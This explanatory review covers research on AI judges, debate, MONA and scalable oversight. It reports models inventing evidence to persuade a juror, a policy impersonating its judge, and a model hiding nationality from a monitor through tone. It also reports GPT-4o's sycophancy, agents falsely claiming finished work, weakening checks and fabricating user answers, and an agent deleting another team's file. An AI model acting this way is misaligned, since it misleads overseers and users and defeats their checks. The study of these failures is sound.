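In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically to persuade, whereas Zhou and Wang trained theirs to answer questions and persuasion was a side effect. Wei and Desai's team used 1,221 criminal trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, to train small Qwen models to play the prosecutor, with a larger Qwen model as the juror. The prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to argue for conviction. After each turn, the juror gave its probability of convicting, and the prosecutor's reward was the increase in that probability.

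The fixed list made fabrication easier to detect, since any evidence not on it had to be invented. With a sceptical juror, who started at a 10% probability of convicting, the smaller prosecutor raised the probability by 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the average number of different dishonest or coercive tactics per trial rose by more than a quarter. The trained prosecutors also invented more when they played a seller describing a house or a nutritionist advising a patient, though they had trained only on trials.

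Logical argument was correlated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but so were misrepresenting the evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change its mind. The reward did not distinguish between these methods, so training could strengthen whichever effective ones were easiest to find. The result for invented evidence differs from Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that false claims did not seem to make AI models more persuasive to people. The juror model may have been more easily persuaded by invented facts than people are. But Wei and colleagues measured correlations, so something else that accompanied the inventions may have persuaded the juror.

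Some of the fabrication was probably not lying. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor models the evidence, along with claims that they or other versions had invented, and asked whether each claim was true. Versions from later in training accepted more of the same inventions as true, and all versions made more mistakes when asked mid-trial. Training had made the models both more prone to fabrication and worse at recognising it, but improving their recognition did not reliably make them more honest. The most successful remedy combined guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples to imitate, and a penalty for dishonest tactics.

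That penalty requires someone to notice the dishonest tactics. In this study, the same Qwen model served as both auditor and juror. It could apparently identify fabrications when asked to look for them, but when deciding a verdict it was more often persuaded by arguments that contained similar ones. Zhou's judge also failed at one task and succeeded at a closely related one. In both cases, the task the developers gave the model mattered at least as much as its ability. However, the fabrication counts depend on the auditor's accuracy, and subtle fabrications that fooled the model as a juror may also have escaped it as an auditor.

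### How closely AI judges resemble people

Zhou's and Wang's results apply fairly directly to developers who train with AI judges. Whether the results also apply to human evaluators depends on whether people and AI judges make similar mistakes.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level mathematical statements and had 48 experts and seven AI judges grade them. Some submissions contained only a restatement of the problem and an error message, because the model writing the proof had timed out. The experts gave these zero. GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge that agreed best with the experts overall, gave some of them a quarter or half of the marks. It identified that there was no proof but awarded marks for stating the problem and for formatting.

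Half marks fall short of the 0.9 that a proof needed to pass, so these cases do not count as false positives. They would still matter in training, because a policy that gets half marks for an empty page has less to gain from attempting a hard proof. The judges also passed proofs that the experts failed, 38% of them for GPT-5.2 Pro and 75% for Llama 4 Maverick. In one algebra problem, the statement to prove was false. The experts gave zero to attempts that missed this, while nearly every judge gave them 0.9.

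AI judges can be stricter than experts as well as more lenient. In complex analysis, several judges were harsher than the experts, apparently because they marked proofs down for omitting steps that a specialist would consider too obvious to write out. Newer judges may also be stricter. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested three cheap judges on 435 competition proofs, of which experts had passed 94. One judge passed slightly fewer proofs than the experts. Based on the reported figures, a majority vote of the three accepted about 21 (6%) of the 341 proofs that the experts had failed. The two sets of proofs differ too much for a direct comparison, but AI judges are evidently not always lenient.

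In both cases, the models that wrote the proofs had not been trained to win approval from these particular judges. A low false positive rate on such proofs is reassuring about the judge's current performance, but the rate may rise once a policy learns from the judge's verdicts. The best judge in Wang's experiment also had a fairly low false positive rate at first.

The experts in Gonzalez and colleagues' study also make human evaluation look more reliable than it usually is. They graded only within their own fields and spent more than 1,000 hours in total, about three-quarters of an hour per proof. The contractors whose ratings train chatbots work much faster. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who also had little time, accepted many more wrong answers from a model after its training than before, much as the AI judges in Zhou's experiment did.

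A judge that says yes or no without reasoning is probably a fair model of a person who glances at an answer before rating it, but it is a poor model of someone who can run a program, look up a source or ask a colleague. People who rate hundreds of outputs may also notice when the same odd argument recurs, whereas the judges in Wang's experiment judged each answer with no memory of earlier ones.

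## Experiments on making approval more reliable

Zhou's judge accepted far fewer wrong answers once it solved each problem itself, but this works only for problems the evaluator can solve. For harder problems, researchers have tried either strengthening the evaluator, usually by having another AI system argue against the output, or changing the training so that a system gains little from plans its overseer doesn't understand.

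### Debate as a game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, a game between two AI systems. They receive a question or a proposed action and take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train a model by having it play both sides.

Researchers hope that people can recognise errors they could not have found themselves. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program, which one system writes and another reviews. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the writer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, which relies on a software library.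 The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. The evaluator now only has to look up which version the company runs.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to work out how much debate could help. An evaluator with limited time who checks answers alone can settle problems in the class NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check. With help from two perfect debaters, the same evaluator can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that theorists believe is much larger. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

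Suppose a board game lasts 40 moves, with ten options at each move, and the question is whether the first player can force a win. A written proof would have to cover every reply the opponent might make on each of 20 turns, or 10²⁰ lines of play. In a debate, one system plays the first player's moves and the other plays the opponent's. They produce a single line of 40 moves, and the evaluator only has to see who won. If both play perfectly, the first player wins exactly when a forced win exists.

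A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), proves that if debate can settle a problem at all, the evaluator can judge the debate in a number of checking steps that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem a million characters long, the base-two logarithm is about 20, although theorems of this kind leave out a constant multiplier.

The 2018 paper also included a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, and the debaters competed to convince it by choosing which pixels it saw. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These debaters could mislead the judge only by selecting from the image's real pixels, whereas debaters who use language can also make false statements.

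### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

A real debater may fail to find the flaw in a false argument, even though a perfect debater always could. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in their research on debate and, in *Debate update*, called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false claim with a 100-step argument in which one step is wrong but none looks wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false and therefore that some step is wrong, but has only a 1% chance of guessing which one. The evaluator sees a detailed argument and an opponent who cannot fault it. Rejecting every such argument could mean rejecting correct ones too, because a correct 100-step argument may look just the same.

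*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a form of debate in which the honest side can win with limited computation. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the drawback is that debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people could check. In the software example, the program's author would have to document every part of it in advance, instead of defending only the parts the reviewer disputes.

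Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own solution, prover-estimator debate, gives the two sides different jobs.

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the process repeats until the dispute is small enough for a person to judge.

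The prover now has to find a fault in the estimator's probabilities, so the estimator wins if neither side can find one. In the 100-step example, the estimator could give each step a 99% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover loses unless it can identify a step whose probability should be different.

An honest prover with a correct 100-step argument could lose in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a *stable* argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the main claim. For example, if a claim needs only 80 successes in 100 separate tests, lowering each test's chance of success from 100% to 99% hardly matters.

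An honest prover can provably win if its argument is stable. An honest estimator can provably win on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable, using about as much computation as the prover. The method therefore errs towards rejecting good work. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrects this.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

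### Training against a critic

The most direct test of debate as a training method is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the feedback.) The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, trained on problems like those in a difficult American school mathematics competition. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy initially solved slightly fewer than the judge but soon overtook it.

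The policy learned to act as a solver, which wrote a solution, and as a critic, which read a solution and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes accepted the answer, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with two kinds of training without a critic. In one, the judge read only the solution. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge.

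| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Using the judge instead of the answer key lowered the peak score by 77.3 − 72.6 = 4.7 percentage points. Adding the critic recovered 74.7 − 72.6 = 2.1 of those points, or about 45%. This share is quite uncertain because the answer key had only one run. If another answer-key run had peaked one point higher, the share would be 37%, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that treating several answers to the same problem as independent makes their comparison look more certain than it is.

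Adding a critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The critic kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. This matters because developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall on tasks without an answer key, so they need a method that still works if they train too long.

The policy trained without a critic learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by the 60% mark almost all did. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy trained with a critic did not learn to do this, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

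Slower training may explain part of this. To keep debate training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The solver therefore had less training in how to please the judge after the same number of steps. Slower training is a less natural explanation for the results with a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. With this judge, adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, accuracy almost matched what the solver and critic reached with the ordinary judge.

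### Why the critics needed word limits

In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to side with whichever wrote more. This harms training as well as judging, because a solver that loses whatever it writes gets little extra reward for being right.

The limits stopped this, but they also leave the critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Even with a limit, the critic was not honest. In most runs, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions but got more reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It sometimes pointed out real gaps and sometimes quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.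 With the weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train only the critic. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct classifications. But it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, so helping the judge took more than knowing which solutions were wrong.

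A concurrent project trained a Qwen3 model on easier mathematics problems and had more trouble with its critics. Kenton and colleagues describe how the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, leading it to reject more and more correct solutions. In a longer format, the critic first agreed that the solution looked right, then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

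Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy. Qwen3 could already solve most of them, and Kenton and colleagues think this led the other team to restrict the model's reasoning artificially. This may explain some of the difference, but the critics in Kenton and colleagues' own experiments also dominated the game until they had a word limit.

The solver in the other project could still improve because, as in Rad and colleagues' model, training needs only a judge that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. But a user who wants to know whether a particular answer is correct can't rely much on a judge that rejects many correct solutions.

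### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how a critic affects a judge's verdicts before any training. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic (the same model in another role) could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was right. The judge's score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to identifying right solutions and identifying wrong ones.

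| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

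The changes for the two gpt-oss models and for the smallest judge are too small to distinguish from zero. In the other three pairings, the critic lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the false negative rate roughly unchanged. The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. (Kenton and colleagues' weaker judge did benefit from a reply, but their policy had trained for the debate.)

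According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In the two pairings where the critic did not help, it classified solutions about as well as the judge did, and the judge checked the work much less often after receiving a critique.

The evidence comes from only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues present the conditions as a hypothesis. In a later account that adds mathematics problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they say that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of capability. That capability does not seem to be the ability to solve the task, since Gemini 3 Flash benefited although it could solve only 13% of the puzzles. If there is such a level, critics may be least useful to the weakest evaluators, who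 need them most.

### People who read debates

Elasky and colleagues review earlier research which found that AI-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques sometimes describe problems that don't exist. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial of AI debate with human evaluators, with 507 participants across five experiments.

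The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules). Each question had one true and one false statement. Carro and colleagues arranged the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

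In the debate group, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate changed people's minds in the right direction more often than in the wrong one, a statistically significant effect (p = 0.028).

The result is modest, however. The reported percentages correspond to 53 correct choices out of 92, up from 38, and 57.6% in a group that size is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started well below 50%, so its accuracy would tend to rise even if people changed their minds at random. The single adviser is also a weak baseline, because Carro and colleagues assigned it the false statement as often as the true one.

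Combining verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate experiment, participants discussed a debate with one another after reading it, but this made no further difference.

On the same debates, AI judges had mixed results: GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In an earlier trial with claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges given human-like personas scored higher with debate than people did, at 78.5% compared with 70.1%.

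### Oversight as the gap grows

Each of these experiments uses a few combinations of evaluator and system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how success changes as the system becomes more capable relative to the evaluator. They had many language models play four games in which an opponent tries to defeat an overseer.

Engels and colleagues rated the players on the Elo scale, which chess also uses. If the opponent's rating in a game is higher than the overseer's by *D* points,

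chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

Each model had one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. When the opponent's rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's, the overseer has a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating these ratings to the model's general ability, and used the lines to predict the outcome when the opponent led by 400 points in general ability.

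| Game | Overseer's task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, so debate's much higher figure is less impressive than it looks. The predictions already assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which a weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 70% chance each give a 49% chance overall. As the gap widens beyond 400 points, the predicted rates generally fall further, with debate levelling off near 50%.

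The fitted lines are more encouraging about debate, where more capable models were better judges but more capable debaters were no better at defeating a given judge. In the code game, general ability helped the opponents more than it helped the overseers. Stronger opponents more often produced a faulty program that still passed its tests, though they were no better at hiding the faults.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability by visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, which are themselves a form of approval. The opponents were following instructions to deceive and had not trained against the overseers. Kenton and colleagues' judge got worse because the policy had learned from its verdicts, an effect that Engels and colleagues' lines do not include.

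### Limiting what long plans can gain

Critics and debates help an evaluator notice bad work. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), is meant to help even when the evaluator fails to notice bad work. It targets multi-step strategies, in which an early action sets up a later reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action *a* in a situation *s* according to

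reward now + expected rewards later.

If an early action leads to a high score ten steps later, training reinforces it, even if nobody understands why it worked. MONA instead uses

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the action leads to. Training can therefore still encourage long plans, but only if the overseer expects each step to help.

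In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each loan after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time.

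With ordinary training, the model did better than should have been possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, it wrote that a Welsh teacher's job was generally stable, but that an otherwise identical English teacher's employment history needed further checking. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance dropped sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality.

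The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions. Both models had the same rewards. A rewrite with a hidden signal could raise the accuracy of the later decision from 70% to 100%, and ordinary training credited the rewrite with that gain. Under MONA, the rewrite was scored only by the monitor's penalty, which was close to zero with or without the signal, so the model had no incentive to include it.

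The monitor had little effect. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The overseer's forecast must not depend on actual results. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with the score that a frozen copy of the model got by completing the task. The hidden signals came back, because the score again rewarded the rewrite for the decision that followed.

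Farquhar and colleagues relate MONA to Christiano's older idea of an approval-directed agent, which also acts on an overseer's opinion of each action, and to decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under decoupled approval, the supervisor rates an action drawn separately from the one the agent takes. If the agent's action raises the rating by interfering with it, the higher rating goes to the separately drawn action, so training does not specifically reinforce the interference. MONA and decoupled approval both try to guide an agent's effect on the future without rewarding it for its own later scores, but Farquhar and colleagues say decoupled approval needs stronger assumptions.

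### The cost of MONA

MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee, as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go-playing program AlphaGo made in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Leading players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer forecasting its value would probably have rated it poorly, so MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move. Christiano's approval-directed chess player misses a winning queen sacrifice for the same reason.

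How much MONA hurts performance depends on how good the reward is. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so limiting the program would only make it weaker. In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they judged that those systems could still do only limited harm.

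MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. A flattering answer still earns its reward immediately, and in the programming task the model could write code that returned the expected answer to each test. MONA removes the reward for schemes that take several steps, but a model that picked up the tendency some other way could still carry them out.

### What the evaluator still has to do

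Debate reduces the evaluator's job to settling a narrow dispute. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to compare models on mathematics too hard for people to mark. Models criticise one another's answers by pointing to specific errors, such as a counterexample or a mistake in algebra, and people decide only the disputes on which a panel of AI judges disagrees. A genuine error shows that the answer is wrong, but an answer may still be wrong even if nobody finds an error.

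The evaluator therefore needs critics that can find the errors, and must be able to tell a sound objection from one that is only emphatic. Marro and colleagues note that some kinds of work have no errors that can be checked in isolation. Bowkis and colleagues worry, for instance, that the studies in a safety assessment might share a doubtful assumption. A critic could raise that objection even if every line of the assessment were true. None of these debate experiments covers a dispute of this kind.

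MONA requires the overseer to forecast which actions will be useful and to divide the work into steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm by itself. This is easier for moves in a game than for a research report, which may reach the overseer as a single step containing hundreds of claims. Farquhar and colleagues also recommend combining MONA with methods that improve the judgement of single steps. For example, an overseer might hear a critic's objections to each step before making a forecast, but the MONA experiments did not test this.

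## Evidence from AI systems in use

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. About 500 million people then used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, which makes this an unusually well-documented case of a developer training a commercial system on its users' approval and getting a worse one.

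### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The update also changed the model's memory and how recent its data was.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI considered this unsafe as well as unpleasant, partly because many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

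OpenAI thought that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example of how this can happen, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66 if user ratings count for 20% of the total score, but the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65 if they count for 50%. The flattering reply wins whenever user ratings count for more than a third of the total, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

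The update went through four kinds of check before its release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not stop the release |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some thought it slightly "off", but nobody flagged sycophancy |
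| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the automated tests that could have blocked the release measured sycophancy. The user trial was unlikely to reveal it, because the trial relied on much the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had encouraged. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and the trial. Only the expert testers noticed something wrong, and they had no measurement to set against the good results. OpenAI decided to trust the users, and later called this the wrong decision.

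The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users' ratings helped make GPT‑4o sycophantic, and their reactions later helped expose the problem, possibly because a person can enjoy a single flattering reply but still notice, after several conversations, that the model praises everything. OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret their first rating, but not when someone follows bad advice and remains grateful for it.

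OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The explanation does fit the trials by Cheng and colleagues, in which people rated agreeable advice more highly even though it made them less willing to repair a quarrel.

GPT-4o did not need to be smarter than its users to mislead them in this way. If alignment is defined as the actual approval of users, the trial was evidence that the update had made the model more aligned. OpenAI rejected the update by appealing to a different standard, its published Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. The company acted as the overseer and treated its users as evaluators who could be wrong.

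Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over sycophancy even when user trials looked good. These changes give more weight to the expert testers' unease, but they still rely on somebody noticing a problem.

### Unfinished work that looks finished

Incomplete work on a long technical task is hard to detect when the report on it looks thorough, whereas flattery is easy to recognise once someone points it out. Greenblatt (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for months on difficult programming and research, and reported in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that the models often stopped early and claimed to have finished. They also played down problems, and on very hard tasks they often cheated without making this clear.

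In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that it could be interrupted at various points. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It did not add the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model's summary described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had carried out the rewrite, it said it had not.

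In another case, a model ran a script to set up some new computers, received error messages and reported that the job was done. Greenblatt discovered the setup had failed when he tried to use the computers. Again, the model could describe what had gone wrong as soon as he asked.

Greenblatt calls this pattern *apparent-success-seeking*, a general tendency to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. He doubts that the models are deliberately sabotaging anything or pursuing one coherent goal. He thinks they more likely learned a jumble of habits that scored well in training.

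He proposes that the cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. As an invented example, suppose a model completes the difficult part of a task correctly 40% of the time. The grader gives one point for success and takes one away for a visible failure, so an honest attempt earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average. If the model skips the part without saying so, it loses a point only when the grader notices. If that happens 10% of the time, the average is −0.1, so skipping scores better than trying. This incentive would explain why the models tended to skip the parts they were most likely to get wrong.

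Some of the behaviour may have other explanations. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room for more text, so it may have learned to avoid being cut off. Some omissions may have been ordinary mistakes. Greenblatt allows for both possibilities, though neither explains why the reports so rarely mentioned what was missing.

#### Reviewers that believe the report

Greenblatt also used separate copies of the models as reviewers. They helped, especially when he told them not to trust existing descriptions of the work. But persuasive write-ups sometimes convinced them that a model had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when he had told them to look for exactly the kind of cheating it had used. Reviewers missed more when they did not know what kind of cheating to expect. When the model doing the work wrote the reviewer's instructions, those instructions sometimes led to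 a less critical review.

The reviewers' verdicts could be only weakly related to real progress, partly because runs that involved cheating achieved less but looked better. A developer who kept the best-reviewed of several attempts could therefore select a dishonest one. Something similar happened in Zhou's maths experiment, though Zhou trained the model on the judge's verdicts and knew the right answers.

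Greenblatt tried making a model work through a checklist before it could stop. The model had to state that it had completed the task and the whole checklist, and it sometimes did so falsely. He estimates that further prompts and reviews designed for the particular problem solved about 80% of one aspect of it and 50% of another. The fixes also made the work slower and depended on his own judgement.

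#### A forecast with a large exception

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, this behaviour would be greatly reduced or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He put the chance of virtually eliminating it at about 45%. Both forecasts are for tasks similar to the ones he was doing, with the difficulty adjusted to what future models can manage.

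He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist, however, on tasks where experts often disagree, programs cannot test the result and checking may be almost as hard as doing the work. Companies have a strong commercial reason to fix failures that customers notice and less reason to fix the rest. The 70% forecast could therefore come true without much improvement on the work that evaluators are worst at judging.

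This evidence comes mainly from Greenblatt's own experience, along with impressions he had heard from others. He says that his use of the models probably made the problems more common and more visible, because he gave them unusually hard tasks and let them work for long periods without supervision. He expects far fewer problems when a programmer works closely with a model on routine code. His examples show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often other people encounter it.

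His observation that models usually admit the truth when asked may not hold widely either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that asking a model whether it had tried to cheat did not reliably produce an admission. Models called their own cheating wrong in fewer than half of cases. They often presented the action as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Asking is easy and worth doing, but an evaluator cannot treat a reassuring answer as verification.

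### How often agents mislead or cheat

Several organisations have tried to replace such impressions with counts. Rogero describes the research organisation Transluce's study of real coding sessions and an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its own tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Anthropic reports figures for its own models, one of which Greenblatt discusses.

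| Who counted | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Real coding sessions in which the agent seriously oversold its work | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Real coding sessions in which the agent seriously weakened a check on its work | 1.9% |
| Gray Swan | Test runs in which the agent cheated | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |
| Anthropic | Attempts at impossible tasks in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated, despite instructions not to | About 20% |
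| Cursor | Successful solutions that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up instead of working out | 63% |

The rates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. Transluce's figures are shares of ordinary sessions, most of which gave the agent little reason to mislead anyone. Cursor's figure is a share of the successes on a public programming test whose answers were available online. Anthropic's impossible tasks have no honest solution, so any apparent success must be false. This makes false successes easy to count, but the rate is weak evidence of how often the same model makes false claims in everyday work.

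Transluce's measure is the closest to what Greenblatt described. An agent oversold its work if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly tested than the evidence in the session supported. A case counted only if the agent could easily have given an accurate report, for example by saying that it had not run the tests. A case was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going into a live product.

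In one flagrant case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a software design and record the answers. Its tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent made up a choice for each one and saved it as the user's decision. The user found out only because they could not remember being asked anything.

At a rate of 1.8%, somebody who runs 20 sessions a week would meet a severe case about once every three weeks. The count depends on an AI judge, Claude Opus 5, which read each session using a detailed set of rules. A second model then argued against every severe verdict. While refining the rules, researchers reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed. These steps mainly remove false alarms and do less to find cases the judge missed, so the true rate could well be higher.

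The judge also had only the record of the session. It could catch an agent that claimed to have run tests when the record showed none, but it was much less likely to catch one that had misunderstood what the program was for, yet ran the tests and reported the results correctly.

#### Differences between models

Gray Swan's tests cover 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes cheating as tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

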